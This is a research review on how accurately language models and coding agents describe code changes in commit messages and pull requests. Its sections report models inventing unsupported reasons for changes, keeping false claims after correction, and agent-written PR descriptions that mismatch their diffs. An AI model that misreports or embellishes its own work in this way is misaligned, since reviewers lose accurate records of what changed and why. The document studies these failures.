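In *Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Code Change Related Tasks* (2024), language models that were only prompted with examples scored lower than fine-tuned ones. Raters scored messages for 100 commits after seeing the diff and the developer's message. The prompted models averaged 2.46 for adequacy and 2.72 for conciseness, while the fine-tuned models averaged 3.29 and 3.78. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to write short summaries. Seeing the developer's message may also have led raters to favour models trained to imitate such messages.

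Xue and colleagues had 16 professional developers rate generated messages for 80 commits. Each developer rated ten commits in a language they knew well, so each commit had two raters. On a three-point scale, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.71 for accuracy, while Gemini and two LLaMA models scored between 1.61 and 1.82 and RACE scored 1.51. The developers were less enthusiastic when asked whether they would use the message if they had written the code. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.28 on this question, slightly above neutral, and the rest fell below neutral.

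In these results, the better language models do better than the older tools, and often better than developers. The results don't establish what a good message should contain. Wan and colleagues compare a precise human message with a generated one that lists every affected file and function, and conclude that current metrics can't determine which kind is better. The answer may depend on the project's needs.

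### Would the raters have noticed an error?

The raters in these studies had the diff, so they could have caught many false claims, but most of the criteria did not require them to. In the in-context learning study, "informativeness" means how much important information about the change a message contains. A hurried rater might count a false detail as extra information, though a careful one would mark it down. Even Xue and colleagues' "accuracy" means agreement with the developer's message, so it does not directly measure whether a message describes the diff correctly.

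Lopes and colleagues scored quality and correctness separately. A message met the quality standard if it described what changed and why. All 108 of ChatGPT's messages did, including the 17% that were incorrect.

One of Xue and colleagues' examples shows how an error can escape notice. A diff in a Java program added the waiting time to an error message in a method called `onTimeout`, which appeared just below the end of another method, `onClose`. GPT-3.5 wrongly placed the change in the "on close method". An evaluator praised GPT-3.5's messages in this example because they "succinctly and fluently describe the specific issues being addressed". The evaluator was commenting on readability, not checking facts, but still credited the messages with identifying the issue. A developer who searched the project's history for changes to `onTimeout` could miss this one. RACE's plainer message, "add timeout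 string to master not discovered exception", was correct.

Even researchers checking for correctness could be generous. Lopes and colleagues present a ChatGPT message about a change from `sort` to `sorted` as excellent. The developer made the change because `sort` threw an error, but ChatGPT wrote that the likely purpose was consistent sorting and that `sorted` was probably more efficient.

A rater who doesn't know the project has little chance of spotting this kind of mistake. Xue and colleagues matched developers to programming languages, not to projects. Some other studies gave raters more information. In *Optimization is Better than Generation* (2025), two researchers ranked messages for 76 commits, and 22 developers from Apache's open-source community ranked messages for a sample of ten. Both groups could consult related project material and did not know which messages people had written.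 Their rankings are therefore more likely to be well founded, but the top-ranked message can still contain an error.

The person who made the change is in the best position to correct a false reason. Lopes and colleagues tested such corrections by playing the developer's part and sending ChatGPT a short correction for each of 22 faulty messages. By their count, ChatGPT fixed the original problem every time but introduced new problems in eight messages. In one case, ChatGPT had said a change to a program's logs was meant to protect sensitive data. The researchers replied that it was meant to reduce the size of the logs. The new message began with log size but kept the claim about sensitive data. A developer who asks for a correction therefore needs to reread the whole message.

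## Can a language model give the reason for a change?

A language model can often give the right reason for a change if somebody has written that reason down and the model receives the text. If it receives only the diff, it has to guess, though this is easy for some changes, such as a corrected typo. Several tools now add issue reports and other context to the prompt. People tend to rate the resulting messages as more informative, but the evaluations rarely check whether the stated reasons are true.

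### What counts as a reason

A commit message is usually expected to summarize what changed and explain why. This standard comes from *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who reviewed research papers and online advice and surveyed 30 experienced open-source developers. About 93% of the developers agreed that a message should do both.

Two of the researchers then labelled 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. On average across the projects, 56% of messages contained both a "what" and a "why", 28% lacked only the why, 12% lacked only the what, and 4% lacked both. The share with both ranged from 42% to 82% across projects.

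The researchers used a generous standard for whether a message gave a reason. They accepted a link to an issue report, and they accepted messages that stated no reason when it was obvious, as in "fix typo a->an". They looked more closely at 252 messages that met the standard and found that up to 49 left the reader to infer the reason. They also checked only that a reason was present, so a message with a false reason would have passed.

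*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition and got a very different result. It took 63 commits from the same collection and separated a change's goal (what the developer wanted to achieve) from its need (why the change was necessary). For example, "Raise the timeout to allow longer waits" states a goal but doesn't explain why customers need longer waits. Of the 63 commit messages, 60 stated a goal and only 10 stated a need. The sample consisted of fairly small Java changes, so the two studies are not fully comparable, but the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap.

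### One diff, two reasons

The online shop's diff raised the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and removed the retry. Suppose one team made this change because its server had become slow. Some customers' orders took 45 seconds to arrive, so both 30-second attempts failed, but a single 60-second attempt would succeed. Suppose another team made the same change because its server was overloaded. Each retry added to the load, so the team removed the retry and doubled the timeout to keep the maximum wait at a minute.

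The two diffs are identical, so a model that receives only the diff cannot determine which reason applies to which team. If both situations are equally common and the model always gives one of the two reasons, it will be right at most half the time. More generally, if p(r|d) is the probability that reason r lies behind diff d, the highest achievable accuracy for that diff is the largest value of p(r|d). A better model can get closer to this limit, but raising it requires information beyond the diff.

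The reason matters when someone revisits the code. The first team can safely restore the retry if its server becomes faster, but the second team could cause an outage by restoring it.

For some diffs, a model could give the right reason almost every time. Nearly everyone who corrects a typo does so for the same reason, and some diffs include a code comment that explains the change. Jiang and colleagues set out in 2017 to "begin answering *why*", hoping a model could learn from patterns in earlier commits. That can work when most changes of a certain kind share a reason.

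Language models are less able to give the reason for a change when people make that kind of change for many reasons. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to Apache Isis that updated the Javassist library from version 3.18.1 to 3.19.0. The linked issue report was about memory errors, which occurred because the program kept creating new objects with Javassist. A model couldn't tell that from the version numbers, since a security fix or routine upkeep would have been just as plausible. The developer's own message, "Bumping version of javassist to latest", didn't give a reason either.

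### Where the reason may be written down

A tool can look for the reason outside the diff, because developers often discuss a problem before they fix it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a commit to OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, with the message "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN lets a program and a server agree on how to communicate. A comment in the code mentioned a bug in Android 4.4, and two issue reports explained that a function involved in ALPN could crash programs. One report also recorded other solutions the developers had considered. A model with access to these texts could explain the commit far better than its own message does.

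To find out how often such records exist, the researchers read the issue reports, pull requests, code reviews and code comments connected to their 63 commits:

| Where someone had stated the need for the change | Commits |
|---|---|
| Only in the commit message | 2 |
| In the commit message and elsewhere | 8 |
| Only elsewhere | 24 |
| In none of these places | 29 |

Looking beyond the commit message raises the number of explained commits from 10 to 34. But a tool with access to all this material would still find no stated need for nearly half of the commits. The researchers didn't search chats or mailing lists, which might have explained some of these commits.

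A coding agent may also find the reason in the task it was given. A request to stop retries from overloading the orders server includes the reason, but a request to remove the retry and set the timeout to 60 seconds only describes the change. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording intentions and constraints in commit messages, argues that agents typically just summarize the diff, which the reader already has. It doesn't count how often this happens or how often the agents had a better explanation available.

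### What extra context adds

OMG, the GPT-4 system that looks up issue reports, was an early attempt to provide this context. *Context Conquers Parameters* (Imani, Ahmed and Moshirpour, 2024) lists six things that OMG adds to the diff: related issues, related pull requests, the relative importance of the changed files, the type of maintenance, summaries of the changed methods and summaries of the changed classes. GPT-4 produces the last three. The method summaries include a "why", the reason a method exists, which GPT-4 infers from the code. GPT-4 could then treat its own guesses as evidence when it writes the message.

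Imani and colleagues wanted similar results from a model small enough to run on a developer's own computer, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On its own, the small model wrongly explained 82% of a sample of 38 diffs. Their method, OMEGA, therefore prepares the material in stages:

1. A script lists each block of added, removed or replaced lines.
2. The model explains the differences between the old and new files.
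3. It summarizes the changed methods and classes, including how the change affects each method.
4. It receives all the context in a single prompt and writes the message.

The researchers measured how closely OMEGA's messages resembled OMG's on 381 commits from 32 Apache projects. They also showed 22 practitioners both systems' messages for 15 commits. The practitioners preferred OMEGA's in 46% of responses and OMG's in 34%. One of the criteria, "rationality", was whether a message gives a logical explanation for the change. The practitioners could see the related issues, so they might have noticed if a message contradicted them, but a logical explanation, like either of the two for the timeout diff, isn't necessarily the true one.

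In one of the paper's examples, the small model almost certainly misread a diff and reversed its purpose. A developer had changed a program that packages files, adding `**/.svn/**` to a list that already contained `**/package.html`. The model's explanation suggested that the program would now package the `.svn` folder, which holds a version-control system's internal records. However, another pattern on the same line already selects every file, so this list almost certainly names files to leave out. The developer was probably keeping the folder out of the package.

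*LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (August 2026) tests the effect of issue reports more directly. Its method, ISAC, retrieves the issue linked to a commit, adds the issue's title and text to a prompt containing the diff, and asks for a concise message. The researchers tested it on 1,061 commits from six Apache projects, using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. They also tried adding the most similar earlier commit from the same project, and replacing the issue with a structured summary that had a field for the reason.

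The scores below are averages of their results across the four model settings. BLEU covers all 1,061 commits. The two human ratings are out of 5 and cover 50 of those commits.

| Material in the prompt | BLEU | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 14.5 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Diff and issue | 17.9 | 3.66 | 4.63 |
| Diff, issue and a similar earlier commit | 23.2 | 3.23 | 4.41 |
| Diff and issue summary | 16.2 | 3.70 | 4.61 |

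Adding the issue raised BLEU by an average of 23.6% but barely changed correctness, since a difference of 0.03 between the averages of two raters is too small to mean much. Completeness, which covers both the main changes and their purpose, improved a little overall but fell slightly for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning. Part of the gain in BLEU may arise because developers often use the same terms in an issue and in the commit message. Adding an earlier commit raised BLEU further but lowered both human ratings.

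The correctness ratings were already high when the models had only the diff, perhaps because the prompt asked for a concise message and didn't specifically ask for a reason, so the models seldom guessed at one. But a top score required the diff or the issue to support every statement, and the ratings didn't measure whether the statements were true. A developer who gave a true reason learned in a conversation could therefore lose marks, which might be part of why the developers' own messages averaged only 4.01.

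ISAC also needs a link between a commit and its issue. In the experiment, the researchers took this link from the developers' finished commit messages, but a tool that writes the message from scratch would have to get it elsewhere. The researchers could not identify an issue reference for 57% of the nearly 250,000 commits they started with.

### A reason fitted to an issue

TraceMsg, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is designed to recover missing links between issues and commits. It also rewrites the reason for a commit along the way:

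1. A model reads each diff and writes a "what" and a provisional "why".
2. For a given issue, the system selects the 2% of candidate commits whose messages are most similar to the issue report. A model ranks these, and the system keeps the top ten.
3. A model compares the issue with each of the ten, using patterns from past fixes, and rewrites each "why" accordingly.
4. A model ranks the ten again.

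In a test on 2,503 issues from six Apache projects, TraceMsg with Qwen3.6-Plus ranked a correct commit first for 89.3% of issues on average across the projects, compared with 78.9% for the best competing combination of tools. Before the rewriting and second ranking, TraceMsg averaged 69.7%, so the new reasons seem to help the model tell similar commits apart.

TraceMsg's messages also seem more informative to people. Six raters, three per message, judged messages for 120 commits on how well they explained the cause of the change. TraceMsg averaged 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for a method by Xue and colleagues and 1.85 for *CoRaCMG*. In one case, an issue reported that data from Kafka, a streaming system, could arrive without a key. *CoRaCMG*'s message described only the new parameter. The message from Xue and colleagues' method also said that the parameter allowed custom keys, and TraceMsg's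 explained that it prevented failures when the key was missing.

TraceMsg had an advantage here, because the other two methods did not receive the issue. The raters also saw only commits paired with issues those commits had fixed. During a search, TraceMsg rewrites the reasons for up to ten commits per issue. Usually only one of them is the fix, and nobody rated the reasons given to the others. Saving those reasons in a project's history might record explanations for fixes that never happened. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the same commit can receive different reasons for different issues, and they intend these versions for the second ranking, not as replacements for the original message.

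Sun and colleagues' tool, Argus, makes reasons easier to trace by summarizing only sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative. It takes these sentences from a commit's message, issues, pull requests and other records, so a reader can check what each summary is based on. On 50 test commits, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Its summaries still received good ratings for accuracy compared with summaries that the researchers had written from hand-labelled sentences. This comparison tests whether the reasons are correct more directly than the other evaluations do, although the developers' records could be wrong.

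### When the reason is missing

If a model has no evidence of the reason for a change, the safest thing it can do is describe only the change. It is hard to tell how often coding agents do this. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) examined 2,823 commit messages from 675 security-related PRs that agents had submitted by mid-2025. C-GOOD, a classifier by Tian and colleagues, classified 70.4% of the messages as stating both what changed and why. The rate ranged from 31.3% for OpenAI's Codex to 79.5% for Devin, another coding agent.

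C-GOOD's labels matched a human annotator's on 93.2% of a sample of these messages, so the rates are probably about right, but they don't show which agent gives better reasons. Devin might have had more information about its tasks or guessed more often. Codex might have left out reasons it had been given, or avoided guessing when it had none. To find out, someone would have to compare the messages with what each agent had been told.

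A model can also restate the change as its own purpose, as in "Remove the retry so that the program sends each request only once". This is true and sounds like an explanation, but a reader learns nothing about the slow or overloaded server. Developers often do this too. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 records of developers adapting "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for coding agents. Most of the stated reasons were an added feature, a newly supported platform or a translation, with no explanation of why anyone needed it. The training data of models trained on commit histories presumably includes many messages like these, but none of these studies measures how often the models write them.

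An invented reason is more dangerous, because someone may act on it. ChatGPT's explanation of the 2010 Android commit is one example, and Zhang and colleagues give another from their set of deliberately corrupted messages. The original commit removed a debugging line that could cause a bug. The stated purpose in the corrupted message was to "improve monitoring", which sounded reasonable enough that an automated check accepted it.

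Prompts can encourage a model to invent a reason by asking for one when the model has seen only the diff, as Lopes and colleagues' prompt and TraceMsg's first step do. Scoring methods that reward any reason, true or not, also encourage this.

Examples in the prompt can also lead a model to give false reasons. *CoRaCMG* gives the model a similar past commit as an example, and its error analysis found that models sometimes attributed the old commit's purpose to the new one and copied old issue numbers. A wrong issue number is especially misleading because it looks like evidence and sends the reader to an unrelated discussion. Such copying could also help explain why ISAC's correctness ratings fell when the researchers added an earlier commit.

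There is no good estimate of how often current models invent reasons. The closest figures are the shares of messages labelled "unsure" in Liu and colleagues' hand count, but that label also covered other kinds of claims, and the models were small.

In the September 30 blog post *Commit Description as a Thinking Tool*, Krishnan (2026) reports that AI makes up a reason when it doesn't know why a change was necessary, and that giving it more context helps. But some information never reaches any tool. For example, the team with the overloaded server might plan to restore the retry as soon as it buys a second machine, but consider this too obvious to write down.

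## What gets left out when a change is large or mixes several purposes?

A one-line summary of a change with several purposes usually has room for only one of them, and it may leave out the most important. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models omit purposes in this way. The evidence is better on how often developers mix purposes in one commit, how well software can separate them, and whether separating them helps reviewers.

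Suppose the developer who raised the online shop's timeout and removed the retry also renamed a variable from `cust` to `customer` in the same commit, to make the code easier to read. The variable appears on three lines in each of twenty other files. A commit or pull request that mixes unrelated purposes like this is called a tangled change.

Each renamed line counts as one removal and one addition, so the renaming accounts for 120 changed lines, while the timeout and the retry account for seven. The message "Rename cust to customer" would describe 94% of the changed lines but leave out the only part that could affect a customer. A colleague investigating why more orders fail to load would probably skip this commit. If the colleague found it and reverted the whole commit to restore the retry, the old variable name would return in all twenty files.

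In *Atomizer*, Mao (2026) describes a real commit from Pulumi, a tool for managing cloud services, that combined bug fixes, new features and supporting updates in 131 separate places across 24 files.

### One line for several purposes

The subject line of a commit message, which is its first line, usually stays short even when the diff is long. *CoCoRerank* (2026) reports on a filtered dataset of 86,688 commits, in which 12% of the diffs have at least 4,096 tokens but 96% of the subject lines have fewer than 16. A typical subject line for one of those long diffs is therefore less than 1/256 of the diff's length. The rest of the message can give more detail, but lists of commits often show only the first line.

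Many projects follow Conventional Commits, which starts each message with a single type, such as `fix`, `docs` or `refactor`. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin, 2026) gives an example of a commit that combines an update to a project's automated checks with a fix that makes a program skip empty lines. The commit's author has to choose either `ci` (for the checks) or `fix`, which leaves the other purpose unrecorded.

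Labeling the shop's commit `refactor` would be misleading as well as incomplete. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behavior, so the label would lead readers to think they can ignore a commit that removed a retry.

The evidence on which purpose a model will pick is only indirect. Dong and colleagues found that older models overused "Fix", which suggests that those models tended towards familiar kinds of change. The message in the Apache Hudi example left out the new feature. A model could also describe whatever takes up most of the diff, which in the shop's case would be the renaming.

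### How common are tangled changes?

Herzig and Zeller, who introduced the term to research on project histories in 2013, studied 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five Java projects. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reports that Herzig and Zeller could not classify 2,498 of them. They judged 298 of the other 549 to be tangled, which is 54% of the commits they could classify but 10% of the full set. Herzig and Zeller's paper estimated that at least 15% of bug-fixing commits are tangled.

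To study the problem, Herbold and colleagues had four people label each of the 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, and counted a label if at least three agreed. The production code in the last column excludes tests and examples.

| Label | All changed lines | Java production code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
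| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement, but someone chose "bug fix" | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| No agreement, and nobody chose "bug fix" | 6.0% | 3.1% |

Only a quarter of the lines fixed the bug, but not all the others were tangled changes. Adding a test along with a fix is good practice, and a message that mentions only the fix loses little. Refactorings and unrelated improvements are more like the renamed variable. They make up few of the lines, but 7.8% of the commits contained a refactoring in production code that the labellers agreed on, and 2.9% contained an unrelated improvement. The researchers estimate that such changes affected the fixes for 12% to 35% of the bugs. This range, which includes Herzig and Zeller's 15%, is wide because the labellers often disagreed about whether a line belonged to the fix.

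Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. Nguyen and colleagues counted commits in 2013 and found that 297 of 1,296 bug fixes (23%) were tangled. Kochhar and colleagues counted changed files a year later and found that 28% had not contributed to the fix. Mills and colleagues also counted files in 2020 and put the unrelated share at 50%, but they treated all purely added code as unrelated, so the true figure for their sample could be as low as 32%.

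The amount of tangling in the shop's commit depends on whether one counts commits, files or lines. Someone who treats the timeout as the commit's main purpose could report one tangled commit, 20 unrelated files out of 21, or 94% unrelated lines. For commits of all kinds, Mao cites estimates from 11% to 40%.

### Long diffs and long histories

A large change can lead to omissions even when it has a single purpose. If a tool cuts off a long diff, the model can't describe anything after the cut. Git normally lists changed files in order of their paths, so the retry could be included if its file is called `api/orders.py` but cut if it is called `shop/orders.py`.

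Omissions from large changes were a severe problem for early neural models. Current models can read far more, but the tools around them may still limit what they read. Copilot's pull-request summaries, for example, leave out heavily changed files.

Koh and colleagues ran one of the few recent tests of shortened diffs. They built 1,750 artificial tangled commits from real ones and had language models identify which of seven types of change each contained. Shortening the diffs while keeping their headers had a limited effect on the accuracy of their fine-tuned model. This is mildly reassuring, but naming a type is easier than describing a change. A file's name may show that a commit touches documentation, but not what the new text says. The researchers also excluded commits above a length limit.

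As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether descriptions by current models become less accurate as diffs grow.

A PR description may have to cover many commits in a paragraph, and release notes may give a whole PR a single line. Combining the commit messages can miss a purpose that is spread over several commits. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (Chen and Hayashi, 2026) gives an example from the Java project mbassador. The developer copied a class into a new file in one commit and deleted the original in the next. Together, the commits moved the class, but neither diff shows a move. Across 32 Java projects, the researchers found about six such refactorings for every 100 visible in single commits. Only about 20% of the related commit messages explicitly indicated the larger refactoring.

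The reverse was more common. About 10% of refactorings disappeared when the researchers combined neighboring commits, for instance because a later commit undid them. A PR description assembled from commit messages could therefore contain a false claim even if every message was true when written. Writing the description from the final diff avoids this but loses any reasons given in the individual messages.

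### Separating the purposes again

If the shop's developer had made two commits, each could have had a short and complete message. Untangling tools try to split a finished change this way by grouping related edits.

Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015), in *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, describe how Herzig and Zeller's early algorithm did this. It compared pairs of changed lines on several measures:

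- how far apart they are in the code
- how often developers had changed their files together in the past
- whether they read or write the same variable (data dependence)
- how each affects which functions call which

It combined the results into a score and grouped lines with strong connections. In the shop's diff, data dependence would connect the new timeout to the request that uses it, and many of the renamed lines to one another. But the algorithm needed the number of groups as input, which a developer's tool would not normally have.

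Dias and colleagues used the timing of edits instead. Their tool recorded each change as a developer saved it. The most useful clues were the time between two edits, the number of edits in between, and whether both affected the same class. A model trained on these clues predicted whether two edits belonged together with 95% accuracy for a developer whose work it had trained on, and more than 88% for a different developer. When seven developers used the tool for two weeks, its median success rate was 91% but its average was 75%, so it must have done badly in some cases.

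Grouping edits by timing can go wrong because people sometimes switch tasks quickly. Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki (2020), in *ChangeBeadsThreader*, argue that no automatic method can be perfect, because what counts as one task is ambiguous. They built an interface for correcting the groups by hand.

Language models can also use the apparent purpose of edits to separate a mixed commit. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements of 44% on C# and 82% on Java over the best earlier method. But researchers often create test cases for this task by combining unrelated commits, which may be unusually easy to separate.

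In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) took 800 real series of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects, merged each series into one diff, and had coding agents divide it up again. Each series had a single author and no more than 48 hours between commits. The researchers compared the agents' groupings with the original commits using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.

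| Method | Agreement with the developer's commits |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Codex | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 with Claude Code | 0.43 |
| One commit per file | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 with Claude Code | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 with Claude Code | 0.29 |

Two of the four agents did worse than the simple rule of making one commit per file. Artificial mixtures were easier, and a basic untangling program scored 0.33 higher on them than on the real series. One real diff combined a timeout fix, a refactoring and details of a new release. Part of the fix was in the same file as part of the refactoring, and the rest of the fix was in other files, so splitting by file would mix the two purposes and break up the fix. The agents often made similar mistakes, grouping unrelated edits that were in the same file.

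A low score doesn't always mean a bad split, since another developer might have divided the work differently. Lin and colleagues therefore also undid each proposed commit separately and checked whether each resulting test failure appeared for only one commit. In the 151 series where this was possible, 92% of the failures from undoing GPT-5.4's commits appeared for only one commit, about the same as for the developers' own commits. Newer models may do better on both measures.

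A split can also break the program partway through. If one commit renames a variable where the program creates it and a later commit renames it everywhere else, the version between them won't work. RucTangle, a tool introduced by Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, addresses this in stages:

1. An agent proposes an ordered series of commits, each with a message.
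2. The tool applies them one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load.
3. If a check fails, it tries a different order, then has the agent revise the plan up to twice.
4. If that fails too, it merges neighboring commits until the check succeeds.

RucTangle split 131 large patches written by Claude Opus 4.6 into a median of eight commits each, and every version passed the check. With four other methods, 21% to 37% of the commit series contained at least one version that failed. The check is fairly weak, because tests can load and still fail. The researchers also did not directly measure whether each commit had a single purpose.

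To test whether RucTangle's split histories were useful, other agents tried to repair 453 faulty patches with or without its commits. With the commits, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for the model Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. Some of this gain may come from an extra hint, since RucTangle also ran the failing tests on earlier versions to identify a likely cause. On a smaller sample, two of four other models improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. In one attempt, a misleading commit message made an agent repeatedly reconsider a correct repair.

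### Do reviewers do better with a split change?

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, ran a controlled experiment with 28 professional developers and students. The participants reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game, which gave an enemy new behavior and refactored a method. The researchers had planted three defects. Half the participants received everything in one PR and half received two PRs, one for each purpose.

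| Outcome | One tangled PR | Two separate PRs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms, such as a complaint that a variable was unused when it in fact controlled how many times a loop ran. It had no clear effect on the number of defects found, review time or participants' understanding of the change. The paper's conclusion lists more suggested improvements as a benefit, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.4). Even the result for false alarms is tentative, because the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

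With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. An earlier study by Tao and Kim found that people answered review questions more accurately when they saw a tangled change split into separate parts. The change in the 2019 experiment was small enough to read in full, and the PRs had titles but no descriptions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reviewers who rely on a summary of a twenty-file diff.

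### Are agents' changes larger?

Whether agents make larger changes than people depends on the comparison. Jiang, Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' patches are twice as large as people's on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which both solve the same problems. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent-written PRs with 5,081 human ones from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub PRs, and found that the human PRs tended to touch more files and to add and delete more lines. Agents may write more code than people for a given task but receive smaller tasks on GitHub.

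The same study reports that human-written PRs often have more commits than agent-written ones, but its totals work out to an average of 18 commits per agent-written PR and fewer than five per human-written one. A small number of agent-written PRs with very many commits could explain the discrepancy.

Agents' PRs seem to mix purposes more often than human ones. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 213 merged PRs written with Claude Code in early 2025 and 221 human PRs from the same projects and developers. They found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the agent-written PRs and 12.2% of the human ones. However, they counted tests as a separate purpose, and the most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix. Much of the difference may therefore reflect agents adding tests, which isn't really a fault. A title that mentions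 only the main change leaves out little when the rest of the PR is tests, but it would understate the PR's scope when an agent combines a fix with a refactoring.

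## How accurately do coding agents describe their own pull requests?

Most agent-written PR descriptions seem to match their diffs in broad outline, but nobody knows how many contain a false detail. The largest study flagged 1.7% of 23,247 PRs as clear mismatches. It used a rough automatic score, and the true share is probably higher, perhaps 2% to 5%. Many of the flagged PRs look like unfinished drafts rather than finished work with a misleading description. Comparisons with human PRs have found small differences in both directions, but they measured text similarity, and a false description can be very similar to a true one.

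### Where the data comes from

Nearly all of this research draws on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 PRs by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). Collection ended on August 1, 2025. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For these PRs, the dataset also includes commits, diffs, comments and reviews.

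The text of a PR in AIDev isn't always entirely the agent's. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin open PRs from their own accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. That developer can rewrite the description under the same name.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) follows AIDev in finding Claude Code's PRs by searching descriptions for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The data therefore omit any PR from which a developer deleted that line, perhaps while correcting the rest of the description.

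### A score in three parts

The 1.7% comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They took the curated subset and kept closed PRs (merged or rejected) from projects with either of two permissive licenses, in the six most common types of task. They then gave each description, including its title, a score:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

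- **Scope:** does the length of the description suit the amount of changed code?
- **File types:** if the description mentions tests or documentation, for example, does the diff change files of that type?
- **Task type:** does the wording suit the PR's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature"? A language model had assigned these labels for AIDev.

File types have the largest weight because they provide the most concrete evidence. The researchers flagged every PR that scored below 0.61.

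The online shop's diff raises a timeout and removes a retry. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, the description "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds, remove the retry and add tests for slow responses" might get 1 for scope, 1 for task type and 0 for file types, because the diff contains no tests. Its total would be 0.60, just low enough to flag. A description that failed completely on only scope or only task type would score 0.70 and pass.

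The description "Lower the timeout from 60 to 30 seconds and remove the retry" would probably get full marks, although it states the opposite of half of the change. It is about as long as the true description, uses similar wording and mentions no type of file. A description that left out the retry or invented a benefit for mobile users would probably pass too. But a true statement that all tests pass might lose marks if the program counted the word "tests" as a claim that tests were changed.

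| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Share flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

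The overall rate mostly reflects Codex, which accounts for 72% of the PRs. If each agent counted equally, the average would be about 3.1%. Rates also varied by task, from 1.0% for tests and documentation to 3.5% for refactoring and 4.0% for routine maintenance.

The twenty-fold difference between Copilot and Devin may be partly due to the agents working on different projects. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, only 8.3% of the curated repositories received PRs from more than one of the five agents. Claude Code's rate is also uncertain because it is based on two flagged PRs out of 220, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.3%.

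### How many mismatches did the score miss?

To check the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 PRs as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.892). The researchers used the same labels to choose the 0.61 threshold. The score's precision (the share of flagged PRs that were misaligned) was 0.742, and its recall (the share of misaligned PRs that it flagged) was 0.548. Those figures, and those for two other methods they tried, imply that 42 of the 600 PRs were misaligned, and that the score flagged 23 of them along with eight that were not misaligned.

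A simple correction removes the false alarms from the 406 flagged PRs and scales up the rest to allow for the misses:

406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 PRs, or 2.4%

This would be reasonable for a random sample, but the researchers deliberately drew PRs from every agent, task type and range of scores, so the score flagged about 5% of the sample, compared with 1.7% of the full set. The sample probably overstates recall, because each missed PR represents more PRs in the full set than each caught one does.

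Another approach is to estimate separately how many misaligned PRs the score missed. Of the 569 unflagged PRs in the sample, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that share held for all 22,841 unflagged PRs, about 760 would be misaligned. Adding the roughly 300 correctly flagged PRs gives a misalignment rate of 4.6% for the full set. This may be too high, since the sample probably contains more than its share of borderline scores. Both estimates rest on only 42 misaligned PRs, so neither is precise.

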